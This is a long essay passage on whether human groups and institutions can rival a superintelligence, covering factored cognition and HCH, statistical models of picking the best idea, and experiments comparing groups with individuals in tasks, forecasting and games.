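A new theory of gravity has to agree with the old theory wherever the old theory works, conserve energy, and account for the observations that the old theory gets wrong. Giving each requirement to a different team and combining the results doesn't work, because the same equations have to meet all of them. Each requirement may be easy to meet alone, but a change that helps one team can ruin the work of the others.

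Once somebody has the central idea, the problem can be divided. In 1907 Einstein realized that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. In 1912 he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help with the mathematics of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had begun in the 1850s. He could have asked any competent geometer years earlier, but he didn't yet know that he needed geometry. After he published the final equations of general relativity in 1915, other people could separately work out what they meant for stars, light and the expansion of the universe. So people often learn how to divide a deep problem only late in solving it.

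An institute can try several ways of dividing a problem at once and drop those that fail, but this takes work too. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out that organizing a group can be a deep task even when the group's problem is easy, and gives an example in which the right assignment of workers to jobs has to be found by trial. A task is deep in this sense if it takes a lot of computation even for someone who has the shortest adequate description of it. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but working out the result of every endgame from them takes an enormous amount of calculation.

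In 2022, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares made a related distinction between parallel research, which a field can get more of by adding people, and serial research, in which researchers need to absorb one insight before they can have the next. He thought that making advanced AI safe requires more serial research than building it does, in which case extra researchers can't make up for lost years.

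It is hard to tell from outside how serial a field is, but simultaneous discoveries offer a clue. People often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, and Darwin and Wallace with natural selection. This suggests that the field already had enough people to take the next step once the earlier steps were done. More people would then have produced more duplicates. When only one person seems close to a discovery, a larger field might make it sooner, because it might contain a second such person. Serial research also limits only the speed of progress. If a theory needs ten insights in order and each takes a decade, an institution that keeps working on it will complete it in a century.

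### Two people or one larger brain

A mind that can take bigger steps gets through a chain of insights faster. In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo claims that one person with a brain twice the usual size would far outthink two ordinary people working together. His reason is that evolution or training adjusts all the parts of a single brain together, for the performance of the whole, while two people have to coordinate through language, which carries far less information than thought.

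Sunehag's paper contains a more formal version of the idea. A group may outperform each of its members and still need more total work than a single system with all their resources, because the group also has to organize itself. This assumes that the single system can use all those resources, and it is not obvious that a brain grown to double size could. Nobody has tested Ngo's claim. Human brains are roughly three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and three chimpanzees together cannot match one person intellectually, but the two kinds of brain differ in more than size.

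Ngo also makes two points in favor of groups. First, people can improve how they coordinate much more easily than how their brains work, because the parts of a brain fit together so rigidly. Second, humans came to dominate chimpanzees because millions of people accumulated a culture over many generations, not because any one human was clever enough to do it. If that counts as something a group did, then watching two people collaborate for an afternoon is a poor way to judge what groups can do.

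### The case for people, notes and time

A group with enough members might get around the limits of individual brains entirely if it wrote everything down. In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the purest version of such a group. A person receives a question and has a limited time, say an hour, to answer it. They can pass smaller questions to other people, who also have an hour and can ask for help in turn, and so on. Christiano called this recursive arrangement HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". He imagined all the people as copies of one person and proposed HCH as something AI developers could train a system to imitate, but it also works as an idealized organization.

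*Factored cognition* is the idea that people can solve hard problems through many small, mostly self-contained pieces of thinking, without anyone needing to understand the whole investigation. For example, if the person at the top is asked for a theory of gravity, they might ask others which observations the present theory fails to explain and which of its assumptions could be dropped. Whoever gets the second question then asks what would follow from dropping each assumption.

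Bostrom points out that one person with unlimited paper and time could work through any computation, so many people passing notes could too. The group wouldn't need to know a clever method. It could list every possible theory in order of length and test each one against the evidence. It would eventually reach the right theory if that theory is short enough to write down and somebody can recognize it.

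The physicist David Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion about individuals. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. Other minds might be faster or have more memory, but people can make up for both with paper, computers and time. On this view, no kind of mind could surpass ours the way ours surpasses a chimpanzee's.

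Pilgrim and colleagues note that a group can keep information indefinitely by copying it from member to member, while a single animal's memories last at most as long as its life. Sunehag describes how communities build on stored results to achieve things that would have taken far too much work from scratch. For example, a student can now learn in a semester what took physicists two centuries to find.

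A large group's slow progress on a problem is a serious drawback, but it isn't evidence that the group can never solve it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), doubts that anyone will settle whether P equals NP in his lifetime. He compares pointing AI language models at the problem to "getting many cavemen working together to get to the moon", because there is too much to do on the way. But the cavemen's descendants did get to the Moon with much the same brains, after tens of thousands of years. One reader made a similar point about mathematics. If AI will soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months, Fortnow's prediction implies that mathematicians wouldn't settle the question in centuries either, yet they have settled questions that once looked hopeless, such as how to pack spheres as densely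 as possible.

### Insight, errors and cost

HCH gives each person an hour, which is not long enough to become a physicist. Sunehag describes how a chess novice has to calculate at length to understand a position that an expert grasps almost at once. The expert can't put this ability into a note, so a relay of novices would have to do without it. In a sense, the numbers in a neural network can record such an ability, since some networks play strong chess without searching ahead and a crowd could do their arithmetic by hand. But those numbers came from training, not from splitting chess into small questions, and doing the arithmetic would not help anyone in the crowd understand chess better.

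If some insights can't pass from one person to another in pieces, a group whose members each see only a piece can't reach them. Experimenters have tried such arrangements with real people. But a research institution can also give one physicist the eight years that Einstein took to get from his first idea to his final equations. Institutions would instead be limited by insights that take longer than a career to prepare for, or that require someone to keep more in mind at once than any human can. Deutsch would say that there are no such insights, since people can always find a better explanation that packs the same content into less space. This has happened often in physics, but I know of no argument that it must always happen. Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence refers only to what humans can't do *in practice*, so he and Deutsch could both be right.

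Errors are a more ordinary problem. If an answer depends on a chain of 1,000 smaller answers, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 23,000. If five people answer each yes-or-no question independently and the majority decides, the whole chain is right 99% of the time, but this takes five times the work. Correcting independent mistakes therefore takes extra time and labor, which limits how fast the work can be done.

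Mistakes that everybody shares are worse, because voting can't correct them. If every physicist assumes that time passes at the same rate everywhere, an institute can check its calculations forever without noticing the error, which would limit what it could discover for as long as the assumption lasted. HCH is especially exposed to this because all its members are copies of one person, whereas a real institution can at least hire people who disagree.

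The total work also grows quickly as layers are added. If each person in the tree asks ten questions and there are ten layers below the top, the answer could arrive within about eleven hours, but the tree has 11 billion places, more than the number of people alive. If 100,000 employees took turns filling them, each working 2,000 hours a year, they would need about 56 years, or more than 5,000 with two more layers. Keeping a library of answers would save a lot of this work where the same questions recur, as they often do in science, but none where the questions are new.

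Testing every possible theory takes far more work. There are about 10^143 strings of 100 letters and spaces, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Formally, this limits only the rate of progress, because the search would eventually end, but it is effectively a ceiling for any institution that could exist.

Sunehag gives a simple example of how much a good hint can speed up such a search. A procedure looks for one correct string of ones and zeros by trying every possible string. Each correct digit supplied in advance halves the number of strings to try, so 20 digits reduce the work by a factor of about a million. A cleverer procedure might need fewer tries, but with this one, a person who could supply those 20 digits would speed up the search about as much as a million extra people trying strings in parallel.

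## Theory: what a group gains by choosing its best idea

A group can ask each member for one idea and keep the best, instead of working through every possibility. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, built a simple model of this to see how intelligent a corporation could be. The quality of each person's idea is drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. In his model, everyone is equally able and thinks independently, and the group always recognizes the best idea.

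No exact formula gives the average quality of the best of n ideas, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains how to compute it numerically.

| People | Best idea, in standard deviations above the mean | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 131 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 165 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 197 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 | 228 |

(Miles's own figures are lower, about 135 for a thousand people, which would fit a standard deviation of about 11.)

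Going from a million people to everyone on Earth raises the best idea's score by about as much as going from one person to ten. A single thinker whose average idea scored 200 would usually beat the best idea from a million ordinary people, and nobody would have to read a million proposals to find it.

Groups gain a lot of reliability by choosing their best idea. One person has a 1 in 100 chance of producing an idea in the top 1%, but the chance that none of a thousand people produces one is about 1 in 23,000.

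Miles says a group will never think of something that no human could think of. His model implies a practical limit rather than an absolute one, because a bell curve has no maximum. A group would eventually produce an idea ten standard deviations above the mean, but if all eight billion people had a new idea every second, it would take them about half a million years on average.

Growth in the table is slow because the table assumes that the value of ideas follows a bell curve, which it may not. Suppose one idea in a hundred is worth at least ten times as much as an ordinary one, one in ten thousand at least a hundred times as much, and so on. Then making the group a hundred times larger makes its best idea about ten times as valuable. An institute that depends on rare breakthroughs might therefore gain much more from size than it would under a bell curve.

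### Similar thinkers and fallible judges

Miles mentions two reasons real groups gain less than his model predicts. People tend to have similar ideas, and those who choose may not recognize the best one.

Suppose the qualities of any two people's ideas have correlation ρ. Part of each idea's quality is then common to the whole group, perhaps because everybody learned from the same textbooks, and choosing among the ideas can't improve that part. The rest has a standard deviation √(1 − ρ) times that of overall quality, so the gain from choosing the best idea shrinks by the same factor. Owen and Steck (1962) worked out the general relationship in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*. At ρ = 0.9, a million people gain only 1.54 standard deviations, the same as ten people who think independently.

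If the judges' scores correlate at r with the part of quality that differs between ideas, the idea they rate highest probably owes some of its rating to their mistakes. M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a paper about AI systems that generate many answers and submit one, prove that the average gain is multiplied by exactly r if everything follows a bell curve.

With both ρ and r at 0.5, a thousand people gain 0.71 × 0.5 × 3.24, or about 1.15 standard deviations. Five independent people with a perfect judge would gain 1.16. The values of 0.5 are only illustrative, but they show that correlation between people and imperfect judgment can remove most of the benefit of a large group.

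Hiring more people does little to make up for bad judgment. If ideas are independent and r is 0.5, a group needs more than 12 billion ideas to do as well as it would with a thousand ideas judged perfectly.

Collecting more ideas can even make the final choice worse. M and Karmakar had a computer generate short programs at random, then used a crude judge that ranked them only by their length and the instructions they contained. The best of 2,048 programs, found by running them all, got 83% of its test cases right on average. The program the judge ranked highest got 10%, hardly better than the 8% for a random program. The judge had done better with a pool of 512, but the larger pool contained more bad programs that it ranked highly. In a second test with a richer set of programs, the judge's choices stopped improving but didn't get worse. The factor r also predicted the size of the loss poorly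 in these experiments, so the 1.15 is a rough guide at best.

When judges can only accept or reject ideas, their errors limit how much a group gains by collecting more. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is right, and the judges accept every right idea and 1% of the wrong ones. For every 1,000 ideas, they accept the right one and about ten wrong ones, so an accepted idea has a 9% chance of being right however many the group collects. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the general pattern, in which small groups do almost as well as they would with perfect judges and large groups reach the limit.

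Under the rule for multiplying odds in *Odds Law* (2026), a second round of judging by someone whose errors are independent would raise the 9% to 91%, and a third would raise it to 99.9%. But if most judges mistake the wrong ideas for right ones, a larger panel that votes by majority will accept those ideas more often.

### Recognizing a good idea

Miles concludes that the people at the top limit how good a corporation's ideas can be, because a brilliant proposal achieves nothing unless they can tell that it's brilliant. His example is from a 2016 match of the board game Go, in which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so strange that a commentator took it for a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten earlier, says on Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human would have played it,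 and that AlphaGo calculated the chance of a player choosing it as one in ten thousand. Miles thinks a committee of Go players would almost certainly have rejected the move even if somebody had suggested it.

If each player independently had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of proposing the move, an organization of 30,000 players would have a 95% chance of including at least one who did. Recognizing that this proposal was better than the others would be harder. AlphaGo had to recognize the move's value too, and as *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* explains, it must have rated the move's prospects very highly to overcome the low probability that a human would play it.

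But move 37 is weaker evidence than Miles suggests when he says that it pretty much won the game. According to an answer to the forum question *what was so great about move 37*, stronger modern programs rate it as very good but not the best move, and it didn't change AlphaGo's chance of winning. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), one of those programs would have made another exchange first and then played the same move. So a committee that rejected it might have lost very little. Experts could also appreciate the move once they had seen it. Google DeepMind quotes Lee Sedol as saying that it convinced him AlphaGo was creative. However, it is easier to admire a move that a winning program has already made than to pick it out beforehand.

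Some ideas are easy to check even for people who could never have thought of them. In 1915, astronomers who couldn't have invented general relativity could still see that it gave the right orbit for Mercury, which Newton's theory didn't. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and M and Karmakar point out that flattery can't influence it. Checking also seems to be easier than solving when the proofs are informal. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three AI models were consistently better at judging the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems than at solving the problems. Where checking is this reliable, a group can get nearly the full benefit of its size.

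Other ideas are hard to check. Miles can tell that a rocket design is bad when the rocket explodes, but seeing the flaw in the blueprints takes much the same skill as designing a rocket that works. M and Karmakar note that nobody knows how to turn a claim such as "this drug target is promising" into something a proof checker could handle.

Institutions also have to decide which ideas to support before anyone can check them. A committee in 1907 would have had to judge Einstein's first thoughts about falling bodies eight years before he had equations to compare with Mercury's orbit. Strategies are even harder to judge, since a government can't fight the same war several times to find out which plan works best.

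An organization that knows who its best judge is can let that person decide. Experimenters have tested how often groups adopt their best member's answer. But if the best judge can't tell that an idea is good and no test can show it, the organization will adopt that idea only by luck.

### Are corporations already superintelligent?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, thinks corporations often miss good choices that outsiders can see. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, his main statement of the argument, calls an agent *instrumentally efficient* relative to you if you can never think of a better strategy for its goals than the one it follows. A modern chess program is efficient in this sense relative to an ordinary player. If one of its moves looks like a blunder, the player has almost certainly misunderstood the position.

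Yudkowsky concludes that corporations are not superintelligences. A company's share price often rises as soon as it fires its chief executive, and in some cases investors had watched the company make a mistake for years but had no way to profit from correcting it.

He accepts that they are superhuman at work that many people can share. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* says that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But it compares corporate strategy to Go. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have picked its best Go player to compete, but that person would still have lost to the world champion.

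When outsiders can see a better strategy, the company has chosen badly, and better institutions might fix that. One example is an internal prediction market, in which employees bet on how a project will turn out. Few corporations run one, and Arbital suggests that the results may be too embarrassing for overconfident managers. Yet even an institution that passed Yudkowsky's test could fall well short of a superintelligence. If it always adopted the best strategy that anyone alive could think of, no human could improve on its choices, but it would still be in the bottom row of the table.

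Sebastian Benthall, a researcher, argued on the forum LessWrong that many organizations already are superhuman intelligences. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI safety institute, had told him that they aren't versatile enough, because no organization beats people at nearly everything from proving theorems to composing music. Benthall replied that only skills relevant to an organization's goals should count. He also counted an organization's computers as part of it, so the size of a human skull doesn't limit its thinking, and pointed out that it can raise money to buy more computers.

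Benthall is right that a drug company does not need to write symphonies. But if only relevant skills count, a calculator is superintelligent too, because it has every skill that arithmetic requires. His point about computers is also weaker if a ban prevents organizations from using the most capable software.

A reply under AI Impacts' article on group intelligence suggests resolving the dispute by treating efficiency as relative. A corporation may make worse choices than a market, which draws on many more people, and still be hard for one person or a small group to outwit. This fits the evidence better than a yes or no answer. It also means an institution can be worth having without being efficient relative to all of humanity. A commenter on Arbital similarly complained that Yudkowsky was disputing the meaning of a word, since a system can be valuable or dangerous long before it is smarter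 than people in every way.

### Ideas built on other ideas

The biggest gap in Miles's model is that people don't learn from each other, so the thousandth person draws an idea from the same bell curve as the first. AI Impacts notes that people in real groups can teach each other what they have found, which is usually easier than having everyone discover it alone. A commenter under AISafety.info's article on corporations similarly distinguishes minds that only work in parallel from minds that somebody has organized, and sees no reason why a clever enough organization couldn't match a deeper or faster mind.

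A group can gain much more by combining the best parts of different ideas than by choosing the best whole idea. Suppose each idea has ten equally important parts whose qualities are independent, and the group can judge each part separately. If ten people each propose an idea and the group combines the best version of each part, the result is 4.87 standard deviations above the average idea, about as good as the best of a million whole ideas. A rocket is somewhat like this, because one team can improve the engine while another improves the guidance, but a theory of gravity can't be divided into parts that way.

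People can also improve an idea in rounds, starting each round from the best one so far. If the new ideas are on average as good as the one they started from, and vary as much as before, ten people gain 1.54 standard deviations in every round. After five rounds, they have gained more than everyone on Earth could in one round.

This is too optimistic for a mature field, where most changes to a good idea make it worse. Suppose a typical change is three standard deviations worse than the current best, and the group keeps the old idea if nobody improves on it. Ten people then gain about 0.004 standard deviations per round, while a thousand gain 0.28, more than seventy times as much. So when improvements are rare, extra people help far more than the table suggests, provided the judges can recognize an improvement.

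The rounds still have to happen in order. If researchers need a year to publish their results, read everyone else's and try again, they can complete about forty rounds in a career.

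## Experiments: groups compared with individuals and with stronger single players

The calculations about choosing the best idea assume that nobody in a group slacks off, talks over a colleague or gives up on a good answer. Psychologists have measured how much real groups lose in these ways. Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, treated what a group could do as a separate question from what it does. *Process loss* is the gap between what a group's members could achieve if perfectly combined and what the group achieves. Jorgensen (1973), in *Group Size*, writes Steiner's model as a subtraction:

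Actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses

The losses can be large even in simple work. In 1913 the French engineer Max Ringelmann published measurements of people pulling weights alone and together. Members of his groups of eight performed at only 49% of their average ability, according to Ingham et al. (1974). Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, attribute most of this loss to poor coordination, with people pulling at different moments. People in groups also try less hard, especially if nobody can tell who contributed what.

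Steiner's model predicts when a larger group should help. In an *additive* task, the members' results add up, so twice as many people could pull twice the weight. In a *disjunctive* task, the group has to settle on one answer, and its potential is that of its best member. If each person has a 50% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one person solves it is 75% with two people and 87.5% with three, but a twenty-first person raises it by less than one in a million. In a *conjunctive* task, everyone has to succeed, so the weakest member sets the limit. If each climber on a rope has a 90% chance of getting past an overhang, the chance that they all get past it is 81% for two climbers and only 35% for ten.

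Research includes all of these kinds of task. Cataloguing genes is additive and finding a proof is disjunctive. Building a space telescope is partly conjunctive, because one bad component can ruin it. An organization can reduce that risk by matching people to parts of the job, as a climbing team does when its best climbers go ahead and fix ropes for the others.

Groups don't always reach their potential on disjunctive tasks, because they may reject the right answer. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 experiment in which E. Paul Torrance gave a problem to Air Force crews of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. When the pilot had found the correct solution before the discussion, one crew in ten failed to choose it. When the gunner, who had the lowest status, had found it, a third of the crews failed to choose it.

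### Which individuals?

Whether groups beat individuals depends heavily on which individuals they are compared with. If an employer can't tell applicants apart, the group should be compared with its average member. If the employer knows who is best, that person could do the job alone, so the group should have to beat its best member. If everyone will be paid anyway, the group should be compared with the same number of people working separately, with someone pooling their results.

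The broadest recent comparison is by Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026), in *The Task Space*. They recruited 1,231 people to work alone or in groups of three or six on 20 tasks, which ranged from unscrambling words to judging moral dilemmas, at three levels of difficulty. They then compared the groups with random sets of people who had worked alone. Groups did better than a random member of such a set in 93% of the 120 combinations of task, difficulty and group size, but better than its best member in only 26%. Depending on the task, groups ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better.

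An earlier experiment, *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, had a similar result. Its 79 groups of about four people scored 9.8 points higher than their average member, but only 0.01 points higher than their best member, who typically scored 51.

In Hu and colleagues' data, the strongest predictor of a group's success was whether people could demonstrate that an answer was right. Groups did very well at unscrambling words and badly at moral reasoning. Making words from a set of letters and writing advertisements both call for creativity, but groups beat the best individual only at making words. Anyone can check that a word is valid, while the groups writing advertisements got caught up discussing whether an ad was appealing. This fits the idea that a group gains most from its size when its members can recognize a good answer, but the tasks also differed in many other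 ways, so it is not a clean test.

Groups of three or six people also did well at thinking of categories for food items, producing about 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. But the same number of people working separately might have produced more in total, and most studies of brainstorming have found that they do. In a group, everyone else has to wait while one person speaks. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck add that the ideas from group sessions are no better on average.

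### Groups that beat their best member

Letter-to-number codes are among the problems that suit groups best. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, Laughlin and colleagues (2006) had individuals and groups of two to five people match ten letters to the ten digits they stood for. In each round, the solvers proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, and then made a guess and learned whether it was right. Suppose A is 5 and D is 9. The answer to A + D is 14, which the solvers see as two letters. They can tell that the first letter stands for 1 because no two digits add up to 20. Longer sums can reveal more, if the solvers can keep track of what follows from them.

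Groups of three, four and five needed fewer rounds than the best of an equal number of individuals and proposed more complex equations. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) likewise found that groups of three beat the best of three people working alone at arithmetic with letters.

These groups did better than Steiner's rule for disjunctive tasks allows, so they must have done more than adopt their best member's answer. Perhaps one person noticed an implication that another had missed. But Laughlin and colleagues found no difference between groups of three, four and five. AI Impacts reports a similar result from a 1952 experiment on the game of twenty questions, in which groups beat individuals but groups of four did no better than pairs. If five people are no better than three at cracking a code, there is little reason to expect fifty to do much better.

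### When the problem gets harder

Larger gains might appear on problems that are too complicated for one person to handle comfortably. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues tested this in *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021) by asking people to assign students to dormitory rooms. Each room had a different value to each student, and the goal was to get the highest total value while obeying restrictions, such as that two particular students couldn't share a room. An easy version had six students, four rooms and two restrictions, while a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 restrictions.

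In the first round, 1,200 people each solved five problems alone. Of these, 828 returned for a second round, where some worked alone again and the rest worked in groups of three. Group members could chat and move different students at the same time. Almaatouq and colleagues compared each group with one of three people who had worked alone. They chose this person either at random or for having the best first-round score, speed, or score divided by time.

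At every level of difficulty, groups scored higher than a randomly chosen person and slightly lower than the person with the best scoring record. On the hardest problems, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and scored more per unit of time than any individual in the comparison. On easy problems, well-chosen individuals scored considerably more per unit of time than groups did.

Dividing score by elapsed time makes groups look more efficient than they are, because it ignores the number of people working. A group of three that works for six minutes uses 18 minutes of labor. An employer paying by the hour would have done better to give even the hardest problem to one good person, provided the others had something else to do.

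Almaatouq and colleagues recorded every move, so they could see how groups used their time. Groups spent extra time exploring after they had found their best solution, and extra time agreeing to submit it. These delays were about the same on easy and hard problems, but the time groups saved in finding their best solution grew with difficulty, so the delays mattered less on harder problems.

Some of the loss looks easy to fix. About 14% of the time, groups failed to submit the best solution they had found, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. A button for saving the best solution so far would help, and a leader with the power to end the discussion might too.

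But even the groups' best solutions, submitted or not, were no better than those of the highest-scoring individuals. This is surprising because the groups tried more solutions, tried them faster and covered a wider range. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the best individuals may have understood the problem well enough to judge a change without trying it. If so, the groups were making up for weaker understanding with more attempts.

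It isn't clear that complexity generally favors groups. Hu and colleagues also found that it did on the room problem, at least when they compared groups of three with average individuals. But in the reaction game Whac-a-Mole, groups did relatively worse as the game got harder. *Better together?*, a study of learners who also assigned rooms, found the opposite of Almaatouq and colleagues' result, with groups having an advantage over individuals on the easy problems.

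### Teams of up to 32

*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) tested larger groups of up to 32 people. Participants had an hour to map the damage from a typhoon that hit the Philippines in 2012, using 1,567 messages from Twitter. They had to find the messages that described real damage, work out what had happened and where, and merge repeated reports of the same event. There were 47 teams, including 18 with only one person. Nobody told the larger teams how to organize themselves.

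Larger teams made better maps, even though people in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone. Those in the largest teams also switched to easier work, spending about half as much time classifying events and about 50% more time filtering out irrelevant messages, which sometimes took only a click. Many members of large teams complained that there were too many people to coordinate. Under Brooks's law, the larger teams could have made worse maps, since none of these people had worked together before and many were confused about what to do.

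Mao and colleagues also compared the teams with equal numbers of independent people by combining the reports of participants who had worked alone. They scored the quality of each map from 0 to 1, giving credit for real events and deducting for wrong reports. For small numbers of people, the combined independent work was generally better than a team's. With 16 or more people, the teams did clearly better, scoring 0.535 compared with 0.348 for the independent people.

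The teams won because they made fewer errors. Independent people together always found a larger share of the real events than the teams did, but their combined list also contained everyone's mistakes, which increased with the number of people. Mao and colleagues didn't give the independent people an editor. One person checking the combined list might have removed much of the teams' advantage, though this would have taken some extra work and would itself have been a very simple form of organization.

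The largest teams did about as well as the volunteers who had mapped the real typhoon over 12 hours. The comparison somewhat favors the experimental teams, because Mao and colleagues built their list of true events from what those teams found. The volunteers therefore got no credit for an event that every team missed.

### Teams that know each other

Nearly all of these groups were strangers who worked together for an hour or less. Research teams last for years, and their members learn whose judgment to trust. In 1989 Larry Michaelsen and colleagues reported on 222 student teams from university courses. Students took each test alone and then again as a team, and both scores counted toward their grades. 215 of the teams scored higher than their best member had alone.

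This is a far better record than groups have in most laboratory experiments, but the tests had many questions. If one student knows the answer to question 3 and another knows the answer to question 8, their team can beat both of them without answering anything that neither could answer alone. The psychologists Scott Tindale and James Larson made this objection in 1992. It is a good objection if the aim is to solve a single deep problem. But an institution that requires many kinds of knowledge mostly needs this sort of pooling from a team.

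Online projects provide evidence about larger numbers of people over longer periods. *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity* (Murić, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2019) examined the activity of about two million users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and 700,000 editors of Wikipedia. People contributed more to projects that had more collaborators, so a group's total activity grew faster than its size. This effect leveled off in larger groups. The study counted code updates and edits but didn't assess their quality. The pattern may also arise because exciting projects attract both more people and more effort from each of them. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people always work less hard in groups. These contributors were volunteers who chose their projects, while Mao and colleagues' participants were paid strangers.

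### Thinking about an opponent

Strategy requires people to work out what others will do. Cooper and Kagel (2005), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, compared individuals with teams of two in signaling games, in which one player's choice reveals information to another. For example, an established company may have high or low costs, and a rival considering entering the market can see only how much the company produces. A low-cost company can deter the rival by producing more than a high-cost company could afford to. To see this, players have to consider their own choice from the rival's point of view.

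Cooper and Kagel set a demanding benchmark called "truth wins", which assumes that a team will solve a problem whenever at least one of its members could have solved it alone. If 30% of individuals find the strategic move, 51% of two-person teams should find it, because that is the share expected to include at least one such person. Teams beat this benchmark in the more difficult games. When the experimenters changed the payoffs, individuals played less strategically than people who had never played before, but teams carried over what they had learned.

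The advantage seems to depend on conversation. In a follow-up, *A failure to communicate*, players received advice from another person but couldn't discuss it. They did much worse than "truth wins" predicts, even though two people had thought about each problem. Many advisers who understood the game didn't pass on what they knew, and many players ignored good advice. Most information in a large organization arrives as reports from other departments, so such an organization is probably more like the advice experiment than like two people talking.

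### Forecasting teams

Good strategy also depends on predicting events. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran a tournament for forecasting world affairs. The winning entry, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and assigned some at random to work in online teams. Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that in the first year, teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals.

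The project then took the most accurate 2% or so of its volunteers, the "superforecasters", and put them in teams of about a dozen. Ordinary teams were about 10% more accurate than the combined forecasts of people working separately, and prediction markets were about 20% more accurate than ordinary teams. Teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. This is a success for organizing people well, but it's hard to say how much of it came from teamwork and how much from choosing the right people, because the project had no comparable group of superforecasters working alone.

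Forecasting also suits groups unusually well. If people's errors are independent, the average of their estimates will be more accurate than a typical estimate, and nobody has to recognize who is right. AI Impacts describes a 1924 experiment in which people estimated the weights of objects. Group averages beat individual estimates, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. Averaging doesn't work for proofs or battle plans, because the average of two good plans may be a bad one.

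AI systems have been catching up with the best human forecasters. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which tests people and AI models on the same questions, found that superforecasters were still ahead. Their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model it had tested. The institute estimated that models would catch up around November 2026 if the trend stayed linear. Companies have released much stronger models since October 2025, so the best human teams may already have lost their lead.

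### Many players against one

Games make it possible to pit a group directly against one stronger player. Four contests are well known.

| Contest | Human group | Opponent | How the group played | Computer help for the group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1999 | Over 50,000 people | Garry Kasparov, the top-rated player | Public vote, one day per move | Yes, many members ran chess programs | Kasparov won in 62 moves |
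| Freestyle chess, 2025 | About 143,000 people | Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated player | Public vote, one day per move | Against the site's rules | Draw after 32 moves |
| Go, 2017 | Five leading professionals | AlphaGo | Discussed their moves, with two and a half hours plus overtime | No | AlphaGo won |
| Poker, 2017 | Four professionals | Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University | Each played alone and they shared notes at night | Not while playing | Libratus won by about $1.77 million in chips over 120,000 hands |

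In Kasparov's 1999 game against 50,000 people, some of his opponents had far more influence than others. Microsoft, which hosted the game, appointed four young players to recommend moves, and for most of the game the voters followed one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush. She worked with a much smaller group who analyzed positions on a public message board, where Kasparov could read what they wrote. Late in the game, one of her recommendations didn't reach the website in time, and the voters chose a losing move.

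The group still did far better than its average member could have. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. The voters had a full day for each move, which removed much of the disadvantage of being slow, and they had a strong analyst whom they could recognize and follow. That arrangement relied on a few people, so another 50,000 voters probably would not have helped.

In 2025 the voters drew with Carlsen. The game was freestyle chess, in which the back-row pieces start in shuffled positions, so neither side could rely on memorized openings. Chess.com, the host, had expected Carlsen to win easily. A year earlier, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand had beaten a crowd of nearly 70,000 on the same site. Two games are too few to show whether crowds have become better at chess. We also can't know how many of Carlsen's opponents consulted a chess program at home, and any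 good one is now much stronger than he is.

The Go professionals' loss to AlphaGo is weak evidence about how much the five players gained by working together, because AlphaGo was much stronger than any of them. The same version had won 60 online games in a row against top players a few months before, and in the week of the team game it won all three of its games against Ke Jie, then the highest-ranked human player. Suppose AlphaGo was 400 points ahead of each professional on the Elo scale, which converts differences in rating into chances of winning. A single professional would then win about 9% of games. If discussion made the team 100 points stronger, which would be a big improvement, it would win about 15%. One game is not enough to detect that difference, and AlphaGo's lead was probably larger than 400 points.

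Cooperation had a better chance to help in poker, because players can share the work of finding a program's weaknesses by trying different bets and reporting back. Four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em each played 30,000 hands against a program over 20 days, with $200,000 in prize money divided according to how well they did. They met in the evenings to compare notes, and about a week into the match they had nearly caught up.

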